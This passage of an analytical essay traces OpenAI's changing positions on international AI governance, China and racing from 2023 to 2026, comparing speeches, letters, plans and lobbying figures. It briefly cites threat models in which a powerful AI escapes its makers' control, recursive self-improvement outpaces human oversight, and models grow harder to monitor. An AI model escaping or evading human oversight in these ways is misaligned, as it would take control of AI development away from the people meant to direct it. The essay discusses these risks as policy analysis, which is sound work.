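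Altman apparently made the stronger claim long before it was common. In 2017 he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer summarises. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, made a broader criticism at the Security Council in September 2026. "The race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices," he said, meaning the companies' choices. He is right that companies decide what to build and how carefully. But the table above shows why one company's good choice might achieve little. Bengio wanted governments to set binding international rules, rather than rely on companies' restraint alone.

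Katja Grace goes further than Bengio in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She doubts that going fast is good even for a purely selfish competitor, because winning would bring little benefit if the first powerful AI is likely to escape its makers' control.

### What a lead could buy

The best defence of OpenAI's position is consistent with most of this. Authoritarian governments do use AI to control people, and some developer will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. That developer can stop to test its system without being overtaken only if it has a comfortable lead over its rivals. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses similar reasoning about power to argue for an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies.

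The Oxford model partly supports this defence. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. Doubling the lead raises that to 0.6, so a policy that holds rivals back can make the winner more careful. But halving the enmity also raises it to 0.6. If a government widens its lead while persuading everyone that the rival's victory would be a catastrophe, the added enmity may cancel the gain in safety.

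Export controls may put the United States a year ahead of China, but OpenAI would still have Anthropic and Google close behind, and it could not spend that year on safety unless they slowed down too. For that, American companies would need common rules or an agreement among themselves.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a country can try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and can negotiate safety standards with its rival from that position. Altman's 2023 proposals to the Senate fit this description fairly well, since he wanted both American leadership and licences. Lehane's March 2025 letter does not, because he asked Washington to protect the American lead but did not commit OpenAI to using any of it to slow down.

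## Did OpenAI return to global cooperation in 2026?

OpenAI returned only partly to global cooperation in 2026. Its leaders again recommended an international body for AI, and from June they wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development. But they often wanted the United States to lead, and they never proposed giving an international inspector the powers that the founders had in mind in 2023.

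There was little sign of a change in early 2026. In January, Lehane published policy proposals for candidates in the US midterm elections. Semafor found them bolder than what many other AI companies would say in public and notably different from President Trump's AI Action Plan, but both the proposals and the plan described China's AI ambitions as a threat.

### New Delhi

On 19 February, Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI" (NDTV, *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others*, 2026). He called regulation and safeguards urgent. He especially wanted such a body to respond rapidly when circumstances change (also reported in Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

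The real IAEA moves slowly. Its members took about six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light, while AI developers release new frontier models every few months. A body that kept up with them would need authority to act without waiting for a new treaty, and Altman did not say whether governments should grant that authority. He also spoke only of coordination, whereas the founders had wanted inspections, audits and limits on deployment.

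Altman warned in the speech that "centralisation of AI in one company or country could lead to ruin", a different danger from the one in his 2024 op-ed. Taken at face value, the warning applies to American dominance as much as to Chinese dominance, and Lehane had asked the White House for "American AI dominance" less than four months earlier. Altman could answer that a country does not centralise AI if it leads but sells to everyone else. The message also suited OpenAI's business in India, where ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Hours before the speech, the company had announced plans for data centres there with Tata Consultancy Services.

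Altman gave the same fear a prominent place in the principles he published in April. He warned there of a future in which a few hold the power, whereas in the op-ed he had warned of one controlled by authoritarian governments.

### A possible seat for China

On 13 May, hours before President Trump began talks with Xi Jinping in Beijing, reporters at OpenAI's Washington office asked Lehane about the summit. He said the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance body that "countries around the world, including China", might join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared the proposed body to the IAEA.

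Fourteen months earlier, Lehane had wanted to deny China all American AI systems and advanced chips. The two positions are compatible, since a government can refuse to sell a rival its best technology and still negotiate with it on safety. But together they leave China with little to gain from joining, which was also the weakness of the plan Altman presented to the Senate in 2023. Lehane was also answering a question, and he said only that China could "potentially participate".

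Lehane suggested building the body by linking CAISI, the US government's testing centre, with the AI safety institutes of other countries. In the op-ed, Altman had listed a network of institutes and an IAEA-like agency as separate models, but Lehane treated the first as a way to create the second. Institutes that share test results can help each other spot a dangerous model only if its developer lets them test it, whereas an IAEA-like inspectorate can demand access. OpenAI did want Washington to make government testing of frontier models compulsory, but that would give power over American companies to CAISI and not to foreign institutes.

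David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the US and Chinese governments might agree on cyber standards because neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI. But he expected the results of talks to be "a little bit limited" because the two governments still had to protect themselves from each other, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*.

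### An organisation that could slow development

OpenAI's leaders came closest to the founders' plan in June. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) still listed international governance bodies among the "more ambitious ideas" for later, and asked the US government to take a leading role in setting common international standards. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up.

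They said OpenAI had "long believed" this. The founders did propose such an organisation in 2023, but Lehane left it out of both of his 2025 letters to the White House.

The new proposal is also looser than the old one. The founders had suggested that developers agree in advance on a limit to each year's growth in capability. Altman and Pachocki wanted a slowdown only "when needed", so somebody would have to decide when to start, probably while one country or company was ahead and had the most to lose from slowing down. They did not say who would decide, or what would happen to a developer that carried on. They did explain that companies cannot manage this alone because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

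In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher. They thought AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They also expected AI's contribution to AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI was therefore building the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. Altman and Pachocki argued that aligning AI is a hard research problem that people will need AI's help to solve. That is a good argument if automated research speeds up safety work at least as much as everything else, but they offered no evidence that it will.

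The plan does not name any country as leader or mention China. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before.

### A forum for those who follow the rules

Altman took a version of the idea to the G7 summit in France on 17 June. Over lunch, heads of government and AI executives discussed an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits the idea to Altman. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the forum would be a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together. Five weeks earlier, he had spoken of including China. The lunch itself was not limited to democracies, since Altman sat next to the president of Egypt, which is not one.

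Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 countries set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis. Its members include China. The board cannot compel members to adopt its standards, so it relies on them to write the standards into their own law.

Altman called for a US-led international AI forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives and independent experts to set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He also wanted it to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited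 aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models.

The offer of access, like the investment fund in his op-ed, gives countries a reason to accept the rules, and the forum could punish a country that breaks them by shutting it out. Exclusion could matter a great deal to a country with no frontier developer. It would do China little harm, because China has several capable developers of its own and OpenAI had moved to block access from China two years earlier.

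Altman also couldn't promise other countries access on his own authority. Shortly before the G7 lunch, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on security grounds. OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Lehane said he hoped common standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", which was both a request to Washington and an offer to other countries.

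Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the companies' proposal but include governments and civil society in writing the standards and make them enforceable. Amodei preferred rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which are more prescriptive than the standards Altman described.

### The contest with China continues

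OpenAI kept writing about a contest with China. Its summer newsletter *Keeping America out in front on AI* called democratic AI the way to protect America's security and competitiveness, including against the People's Republic of China, the country's "biggest strategic competitor". OpenAI asked for policies that would help extend the American lead, and for more cooperation among AI safety institutes "so democracies and like-minded nations" could share evaluations. As in 2025, it argued that differing state laws would slow American developers while China pursued a national strategy.

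At the end of July, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) called the choice between democratic and authoritarian control the "spine" of Altman's idea of democratic AI. Stan traced that choice mainly to the 2024 op-ed, so the newsletter is better evidence that OpenAI was still using the argument in 2026.

Two days after Stan's article, Altman told people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, as Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported. If a law slowed only American developers, it would shrink the lead that OpenAI said in its newsletter it wanted to extend. A company can consistently want both a slowdown and a larger lead only if it expects the lead to be large enough to give some of it up, or expects China to slow down too.

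In an August podcast interview, Altman again warned of the danger of a few companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He said he wanted people "to deeply control the future".

### Lehane asks for binding rules

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety regulation before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support. In March 2025 he had wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. In its June agenda, OpenAI still favoured overriding them, but only once a comprehensive federal law was in place.

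He wanted the requirements to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. The founders had made a similar argument in 2023, when they warned against "water[ing] down the focus" on superintelligence by applying the same standards to much weaker technology (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

Lehane asked for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. Compatible approaches would require less of governments than a common rule, because each could keep its own law as long as the laws worked together.

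Lehane wrote about winning, though he did not mention China. He argued that the "United States cannot win the AI era on capability alone" because people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust. He now presented regulation as a condition of lasting American leadership, after treating it in 2025 as a handicap in the race.

A few days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported letting independent evaluators into the labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*.

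### The standards proposal of 21 September

OpenAI published its most detailed international plan of the year, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. The company was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. It said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, but warned that if it came without safeguards, people might no longer understand the research they were supposed to oversee and could lose practical control over AI development.

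The first part of the plan was a mechanism for aligning national and international standards. AI safety institutes would work through CAISI on common benchmarks and risk assessments. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists India, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea, but not China, among the countries in the networks that OpenAI wanted to use.

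The second part was a shared way to measure AI progress and report incidents. Institutes would agree on severity levels and on how serious an incident must be before a developer reports it. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, 2026).

A common scale of severity is the part of the plan most useful for dealing with China. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Both sides would need to agree on what counts as such an incident. Otherwise one government may stay silent about an event that the other would consider an emergency. In 2025 Lehane had proposed no way to warn a Chinese developer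 of a danger. A common scale would make such a warning easier to give, though China is not among the partners OpenAI listed.

OpenAI said these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. Its international proposal was thus much weaker than the binding domestic regulation Lehane had asked Congress for twelve days earlier. The two are compatible, since international standards often become binding only when countries put them into law.

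OpenAI argued for American leadership partly because, by acting now, Washington could shape the global framework instead of watching a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" take hold. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* reports that OpenAI also warned that failing to lead might weaken the networks the United States and its allies already have. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, noted that Washington was meanwhile making tentative approaches to China.

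The next day Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI, and called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Baker was more hopeful than Altman had been in 2024, when he said there was "no third option", but talking is a much smaller step than setting joint standards.

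### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September Altman briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman saw two main dangers: people losing control of the future to AI, and AI putting too much power in too few hands. The second danger could come from an American company as well as from an authoritarian government.

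He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Taken literally, this would stop frontier development, because no developer can show that the risk is zero. His practical rule was less strict. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make "a strong case" that it will stay under human control, but he didn't say who should judge that case.

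Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He had already called for trust "in a verifiable way" in his Beijing speech. Verification would require outsiders to examine models or training records, but he did not propose an agency with the right to do so.

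He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. In Stanciuc's account of the speech, he does not call for American leadership, although OpenAI had done so two days earlier. He also did not call for it in Beijing in 2023, as far as press reports show.

### Would Washington lead such a body?

OpenAI was asking the US government to lead an effort that the government might not want. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, Claims Journal reported in May. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House office to which Lehane sent his 2025 letters, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's 2026 proposal for pacing frontier AI development, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't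 Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

The September plan seems to meet these objections better than an IAEA would. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, the other institutes to their own governments, and no country would hand control to a central authority. Kratsios could accept common tests while still opposing a global regulator. But in June Altman and Pachocki had wanted a way to slow development everywhere when necessary, and a network that every government is free to ignore could not reliably do that. To get that, OpenAI would have to persuade the administration to accept much more than the September plan, and the administration would then have to persuade Beijing.

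### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published the essay "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed two principles for the whole industry, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

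Altman and Brockman argued that humans might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control, and they asked other leading developers to promise the same. In 2023, they and Sutskever had argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They now accepted that not building it could be the better choice, at least in principle.

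To set the thresholds, they suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are those probabilities, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

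A perplexity threshold measures the trained model itself, so unlike the compute threshold in the 2023 plan, it would not grow weaker as training methods improve. Developers can also estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they would have some warning before reaching the limit.

Perplexity would still be hard to use as the basis for an international rule. A model scores too well on text it saw in training, and a model trained mostly on Chinese would look weaker on an English test. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do once their developers train them to use tools. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much smarter than people a model is, because language models became better than people at predicting text years ago.

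Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, because models have become harder to monitor as they improve. In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki had already asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

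OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. In the Oxford race model, a team that is careful when its rivals are not faces the same disadvantage.

Altman and Brockman said little about other countries. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they treated national interests as one of three perspectives on AI, alongside commercial competition and the interests of humanity. They noted that governments see AI as important to security and the economy. Their request to "every frontier lab" would cover DeepSeek as well as Google, but neither their statement nor Altman's accompanying post on X appears to include a way to bring in Chinese developers. Altman wrote that "society" would soon have to decide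 how much smarter than people AI should become, but he didn't say which institution would decide for the world.

### The texts compared

The table uses the same six headings for each text. "None stated" means the text, or the press accounts of it, contains no answer.

| Text | Danger named | Partners | China's role | Institution | Power to enforce | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' post, May 2023 | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | Leading developers, major governments | None stated | IAEA-like agency | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | None stated |
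| Altman in the Senate, May 2023 | Dangerous models; China making faster progress | Congress, other countries | Competitor | US licensing agency, then global standards | Licences at home, chip supply abroad | United States |
| Altman in Beijing, June 2023 | Unsafe advanced AI | Researchers everywhere, great powers | Contributor to safety research | IAEA as an example | None stated | None stated |
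| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | Authoritarian governments in the lead | Allies, the global South | Rival | Several models, including the IAEA | Computing fund for countries that accept its protocols | United States |
| Lehane's letter, March 2025 | CCP-built AI prevailing | Countries committed to democratic principles | Rival, denied chips and models | No international agency | Export controls | United States |
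| Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 | AI centralised in one company or country | The world in general | None stated | IAEA-like body | None stated | None stated |
| Lehane's briefing, May 2026 | Unsafe systems | Countries around the world | Possible member | IAEA-like body of linked institutes | None stated | United States |
| Altman and Pachocki's plan, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk, concentrated power | Leading AI efforts | None stated | International organisation | Coordinated slowing, by unstated means | None stated |
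| Altman in the Financial Times, July 2026 | Unsafe racing, one dominant country | Nations and companies that follow the rules | None stated | International forum | Loss of access to the technology | United States |
| OpenAI's newsletter, summer 2026 | China overtaking America, unsafe models | Democracies and like-minded countries | Competitor | CAISI and linked institutes | Federal review of models | United States |
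| Standards proposal, 21 September 2026 | Loss of control through self-improvement | India, Japan, Britain and others | None stated | Network of institutes | None by default | United States |
| Altman at the UN, 23 September 2026 | Loss of control, concentrated power | Governments, operators, experts | None stated | Common standards, secure channels | Verification, by unstated means | None stated |
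| Altman and Brockman's essay, November 2026 | Superintelligence beyond human control | Other leading developers | None stated | Industry standards | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI's position in 2026 most resembled Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he called for binding rules for the most capable American models, international standards and American leadership. By September 2026 the company was asking for all three again. It had not returned to the position in the founders' post, the only text in the table that proposes giving an international agency the power to inspect a project and restrict what its owner does with it.

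The fear of concentrated power departed from the op-ed and from Lehane's 2025 letter because it applied to OpenAI and the United States too. The willingness to slow down was also a departure. But OpenAI was still unclear about China's role. Of the eight texts from 2026, one describes China as a possible member, one describes it as a competitor, and six give it no role. A worldwide slowdown would need Chinese developers to take part, but Lehane raised Chinese membership only when a reporter asked about the summit.

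## What drove the change?

No known document explains why OpenAI's leaders went from appealing for global cooperation to describing a contest with authoritarian states, or why they partly reversed course in 2026. Former employees have described disputes over safety, security and the idea of a race, but none has explained how Altman came to write the July 2024 op-ed. One therefore has to judge each explanation by what it predicts about when the language would change, who would hear it, and what OpenAI would ask for.

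The possible causes are OpenAI's need for money and computing power, its wish to avoid regulation, politics in Washington, changes among its staff and directors, competition from China, and a real change of mind. Altman's beliefs may also have hardly changed. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the op-ed, the 2025 letters and the 2026 appeals may have had different causes.

### What former employees have said

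Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy and on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI disbanded his team. In his farewell post, Brundage also objected to calls for democracies to race against autocracies. He feared that such zero-sum thinking would increase the risk of developers cutting corners on safety and of an attack on Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips.

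Altman had made such a call three months earlier. Brundage listed him among the many people who commented on drafts of the post, so Altman probably knew that one of his senior policy advisers disagreed with him. But Brundage did not say what had led Altman to his view.

OpenAI's leaders may once have planned to fund AGI by having the US, Chinese and Russian governments bid against one another for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay on superintelligence was read in Washington, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had heard this from several people, as Al-Sibai reported. The claim is hearsay, and OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner two months earlier. If the claim is true, the company's leaders did not always think it essential that a democracy should control AGI.

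Aschenbrenner also said that he warned OpenAI's board in 2023 that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. By his account, someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. In the op-ed a year later, Altman put protection against such theft first among his four measures. Aschenbrenner was a party to the dispute, but if he remembers it correctly, the company's attitude changed a good deal in that year.

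### Money, chips and power

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips. One percent of the lower figure would have been several times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Altman had spoken to investors in the United Arab Emirates and to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He later said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion.

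In March 2024 the Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate that could cost $100 billion. A company with plans on this scale depends on the federal government in ways that a research laboratory mostly doesn't. Washington can block foreign investment on security grounds, and it decides which chips may go to the Gulf. Officials must also approve power plants and transmission lines. A company in this position has a good reason to persuade officials that data centres serve national security, and Altman made that argument in his July 2024 op-ed.

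The easiest explanation for the op-ed's timing is that OpenAI's needs had changed. The company had needed billions of dollars since 2019, but Microsoft's cloud could meet most of its needs. By 2024 it wanted new power stations, and the op-ed's requests for infrastructure and clear export rules were ones a data-centre builder would make.

The need for capital may also explain why Altman stressed which side OpenAI was on. An American official deciding whether to allow projects that combined Gulf money with American chips would want that assurance, and Altman had given it at Brookings in May 2024.

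President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, with Altman, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him. The partners planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI and help protect the national security of America and its allies. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, were to provide the first equity.

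OpenAI was taking an autocracy's money for a project it justified by the need for American leadership. That is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to autocratic involvement in AI, though it fits a narrower wish to stay ahead of China. In May 2025, one day after OpenAI announced Stargate's expansion to other countries, Altman urged senators to ensure that AI would be led by America and built on democratic values (Fortune, 2025).

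The need for capital is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's softer tone in 2026. The company was still trying to build enormous data centres when Altman warned in New Delhi against centralising AI in one country. Perhaps foreign customers had become so important that a contest between two camps was bad for business, but this is a guess, and an explanation that fits both a harder and a softer tone doesn't predict much.

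### Rules OpenAI did not want

OpenAI resisted regulation of its existing products before it asked for an international inspector. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, which TIME obtained and published the following June, the company argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, the category that faced the heaviest duties under the draft EU AI Act. The European Parliament later adopted a text that did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but this does not show how much OpenAI's paper influenced the decision.

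In June 2023 Altman reminded US senators that many laws already applied to OpenAI's products. He was therefore asking for light rules on current models and strict rules on future ones before he said much about authoritarian AI.

A California bill, SB 1047, tested that position in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Altman had asked the US Senate for roughly similar audits and safety standards. On 21 August, less than four weeks after the op-ed, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's author that OpenAI opposed the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models so that the United States could lead on global standards.

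Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position. Kwon's preference for a federal law was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he said he wanted a national agency. But Congress had enacted neither, so defeating the California bill left the company with fewer obligations.

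The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In a 2024 news article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali, congressional staff and advocates described large technology companies supporting regulation in public while pushing for light or voluntary rules in private.

Copyright is the best example of OpenAI finding a new justification for an old interest. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for training on its articles. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, published the next month, OpenAI argued that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Fourteen months later, Lehane presented being able to train on such material as a condition of beating China. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that both OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known.

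OpenAI's interest in lighter rules explains much of what it requested in 2025, especially preemption and fair use. It explains the timing of the change less well, because the company had the same interest in 2022 and 2023 and defended it without talking about democracy and autocracy.

### The election

Altman published the op-ed on 25 July 2024, four days after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, so Trump's victory in November cannot have caused it. Altman may still have been preparing for the election, since both parties supported competition with China and his argument would have suited either winner. In the interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he said the next president, whoever it was, would have to make "some very substantial decisions" about AI.

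The election helps explain the difference between the op-ed and Lehane's letter. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer quoted the remark in describing how clearly officials had signalled which ideas they would support. Lehane sent his letter a month after Vance's remark and left out the international agency that Altman had listed as an option in July 2024.

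OpenAI's leaders also courted Trump personally. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Planet Chronicle, a partisan outlet. It also listed earlier gifts from Altman to left-wing causes and from Lehane to two Democratic politicians. At the Stargate announcement, Altman told Trump that the project would not have been possible without him, although construction at its first site, in Texas, had begun under Biden. The next day, Altman wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view of him.

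*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. They also funded Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 that opposes strict state rules on AI. These gifts, all made after the op-ed, are evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted the new administration's goodwill, but not that they had adopted the language of rivalry to get it.

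### What the lobbying figures can show

OpenAI began federal lobbying in November 2023, according to Legis1, six months after Altman had testified to the Senate. Its own disclosures show rapid growth from a low base:

| Period | OpenAI's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2023 | $0.26 million |
| 2024 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million |
| January to September 2026 | About $3.7 million |

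The figures to the end of 2025 are sums of the quarterly filings compiled by Ithildin, an unofficial database. They match those in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which gives just under $3 million for 2025, up about 70 percent on the year before. Ithildin's own total is higher because it adds the fees reported by outside lobbying firms. This probably counts some money twice, since a company with its own lobbyists normally includes those fees in its filing.

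OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), $1.2 million in the second (Quartz, 2026) and $1.53 million in the third (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). It still spent little by the industry's standards. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, almost nine times as much as OpenAI.

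OpenAI's lobbying spending fell slightly around the time of the op-ed, from $480,000 in the second quarter of 2024 to $430,000 in the third. One would expect it to have risen if a lobbying campaign had produced the new language. The sharpest increase came a year later, when spending rose from $620,000 to $920,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Spending reached new records in 2026, as OpenAI's leaders returned to asking for binding rules and international standards.

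The totals also don't show what a company is asking for. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that all the money was on the side of "no regulation, no accountability", but POGO noted that some of the companies favoured more oversight. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. That protection would help OpenAI coordinate with its rivals on safety, which its founders wanted in 2023 but competition law can make risky.

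### Who left and who arrived

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had all voted to remove him, left the board, though Sutskever had since signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return.

Toner had studied Chinese AI for years. In June 2023, the month of Altman's Beijing address, she and two co-authors argued in Foreign Affairs that China was weaker in AI than many Americans believed and that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead. When she left, OpenAI lost a director who could have challenged the premise of its later letters. But the dismissal was not about China, and Altman kept recommending an international agency for another six months.

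Sutskever left the company in May 2024, the only one of the 2023 post's three signatories to leave. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superintelligence control work with him, resigned the same week and complained that safety had taken second place to products. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, also left. Fortune (2024) reported that she wrote that many remaining colleagues were still working on policy and ethics. Some worked on "confidence-building measures", the diplomatic term for steps that rival states take to reduce mistrust. OpenAI therefore still had people who knew how to cooperate with a rival, regardless of how much influence they had.

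Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half the staff who had worked on AGI safety had left by August. The departures may have made the op-ed easier to write, or the company's direction may have driven these people away. Brundage's comments about a race between democracies and autocracies fit the second possibility better, at least in his case.

OpenAI also recruited people with Washington experience. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined the board on 13 June, six weeks before the op-ed. He sat on its safety and security committee, and security was the first measure Altman proposed in the op-ed. This suggests Nakasone may have influenced it, but Altman had already discussed the theft of model weights at Brookings in May, and OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses of its models in January.

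Lehane joined in 2024 and was running global affairs by the autumn. He certainly shaped the 2025 letters, which he signed. No public evidence shows whether he contributed to the op-ed. Altman's statements at Brookings and in the Senate show that he could make the case for American leadership without Lehane.

### Competition from China

DeepSeek's R1 cannot have started the shift, although Lehane emphasized it heavily in March, because it was released on 20 January 2025, almost six months after the op-ed. Chinese models had been improving before then, and DeepSeek's V2 had set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024. But to support his warning in the op-ed, Altman cited a remark by Putin and a Chinese government plan, both from 2017, rather than a recent Chinese model.

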